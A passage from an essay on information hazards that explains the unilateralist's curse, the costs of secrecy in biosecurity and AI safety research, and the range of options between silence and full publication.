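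A careful procedure at one institution can't stop another from publishing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied what happens when several well-meaning people can each release something. In their model, everyone estimates the value of releasing it, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each of $N$ people has a chance $p$ of mistaking a harmful release for a good one, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

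$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

Suppose four editors have the same harmful story, and each independently has a 16% chance of underrating the harm and publishing it. The chance that all four hold back is $0.84^4$, or about 50%. With 20 editors, the chance that at least one publishes is 97%. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or reckless, because whoever underrates the harm most decides whether the story comes out. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse.

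Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can share their information and reasoning, although whether to share may be what they disagree about. Each person can require a larger expected benefit before acting, in case they are the most optimistic member of the group. Or they can leave the decision to a vote, an institution or a person they agree on, and still think the decision is wrong.

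The unilateralist's curse model fits a first, irreversible release better than it fits repetition. Once a fact is in every newspaper, the next writer no longer decides for everyone whether it becomes public, and holding back protects nobody. The curse also weakens when each repetition adds only a little attention. If 100 bloggers could each contribute a hundredth of the possible harm and 16 wrongly decide to publish, they cause 16% of the harm, whereas a single misjudged first release causes all of it.

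But some repetitions matter almost as much as a first release. A front-page story about an obscure paper, the first usable compilation of scattered facts and an official confirmation can each change what many people know or believe. Anyone able to take one of these steps can do so even if the others who could take it object, so the curse applies fully. An editor who seems to be the first to notice a striking public fact should also ask whether others noticed it earlier and chose to say nothing.

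*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has often benefited humanity, citing Harriet Tubman and the medical pioneer Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a principle of conforming more would slow progress in general. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably disapproved. But they argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse can be real even if it has usefully offset excessive deference in the past.

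The objection shows that the remedy should depend on the harm, although lists of heroes can't settle the question. Ellsberg revealed government actions that the public had a strong claim to know about, whereas a laboratory method gives citizens much less to judge. According to the essay too, sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor there. The horsepox paper, which Lewis discussed as a possible case of the unilateralist's curse, suggests they can matter more.

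Review procedures can also withhold too much. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience described the review of an early report on AI-designed proteins, work that *Science* later published with restricted files. According to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), he found that reviewers' opinions varied widely and the least risk-tolerant tended to have outsized influence, because authors removed information until everyone was satisfied. If four reviewers each have a veto and a 16% chance of mistaking a useful paper for a harmful one, they will block it about half the time. A majority vote among them would make them less likely to block a useful paper or approve a harmful one.

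### What caution costs

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* contains the views of 11 biosecurity experts on information hazards, and several think the field is too secretive. One said that a few people had used concerns about these hazards to gain a great deal of power, and that their reasoning on other subjects, where the expert could check it, had too many mistakes to justify such trust. People outside this group can't correct errors in threat assessments they aren't allowed to read.

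When another expert entered the field, they found it surprisingly hard to learn even what problem everyone was trying to solve. Newcomers in that position can't set their own priorities, so they defer to whoever seems to know. Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that caution has these effects and call them "awful".

Secrecy can weaken defences directly. One expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours complained that the US government gives the companies that check DNA orders only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. The companies therefore can't check for the rest.

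Caution also limits the evidence researchers can gather. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how information hazards and legal limits lead them to test AI systems on harmless substitutes for weapons work. This leaves a gap in the evidence and makes it less certain how large the risks are. That uncertainty then becomes a reason for more caution, which makes the gap harder to close.

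Eleven anonymous experts can't show how common these problems are, and they disagree. One of them worries particularly about attention hazards and would disclose information publicly only when there is no other way to reach the intended audience. But even if the critics exaggerate, people who keep information secret should be held accountable for that decision.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee decide what to withhold, with a named outside reviewer for the more important claims. The committee then publishes a log entry with its members' names, the categories of material withheld and a date for reconsidering the decision. Outsiders can challenge the decision and see who is responsible for it and whether a committee withholds nearly everything, though they still can't check the reasoning in full. The log could itself attract curiosity,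 as a failed attempt at suppression can, so its categories would have to be broad.

Caution harms newcomers less if someone tells them what they may discuss, which is the purpose of the list of safe examples. Defenders such as DNA screeners need more information than the list provides, and the obvious remedy is to give it to them privately. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that vetting people is hard and that some trusted insiders have turned out to be dangerous. These risks are a good reason to keep the group small, but not to exclude the people whose job is to stop an attack.

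### Between silence and full publicity

Writers and researchers have many choices besides saying nothing and telling everyone:

- They can tell only the people able to fix the problem, as in the letter to the towns.
- They can issue a public warning that explains what to do but not how the attack works.
- They can publish overall results and keep back the tools. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how online posts affect the sources that AI search tools cite, takes this course. Its authors withhold the templates that would make manipulation easier.
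- They can delay or remove particular methods. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that institutions and journals review risky manuscripts before submission and agree on criteria for doing this.
- They can put sensitive files under controlled access, with a record of who has used them. More than 100 researchers have endorsed treating some biological data much like health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).
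- They can publish everything in a specialist journal, in measured language and without a press release.
- They can discuss a public hazard without linking to it, as Esvelt did when he left out his citations.

The right choice depends on which kind of harm is likely. Zhang describes the study of novices and language models as a potential attention hazard. The paper leaves out operational details, but its main result can still attract attention. The justification for publishing is that hiding the result would hinder the development of safeguards. This is plausible because AI companies and governments can act on the finding.

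*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* also argues that manipulators can already buy the know-how from commercial providers. This is better than most arguments that information is already public, because a working market is evidence that attackers have the information, not just that they could find it. The argument doesn't apply to people who had never thought of manipulating AI search, so the authors still have good reason to withhold the templates.

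Controlled access costs money and can shut out legitimate users. At the National Academies workshop, Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that academics and small companies couldn't pay for such systems without government help. Another speaker suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules.

The wording can also depend on the audience. One expert told 80,000 Hours that security professionals might get a detailed account, the wider biosecurity community a more general one, and the public one that doesn't mention deliberate misuse. Another thought that exotic stories about garage-built weapons inspire attackers more than the reality does, and preferred to explain how slow, expensive and likely to fail such a project would be. That explanation may also give governments less reason to pay for defences.

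Nobody can withdraw a fact once it is public, so someone who is unsure can start with a narrow release and widen it later. This works only if somebody sets a date to reconsider, because a temporary restriction can easily become permanent. Such a deadline might have helped in the toxin H case.
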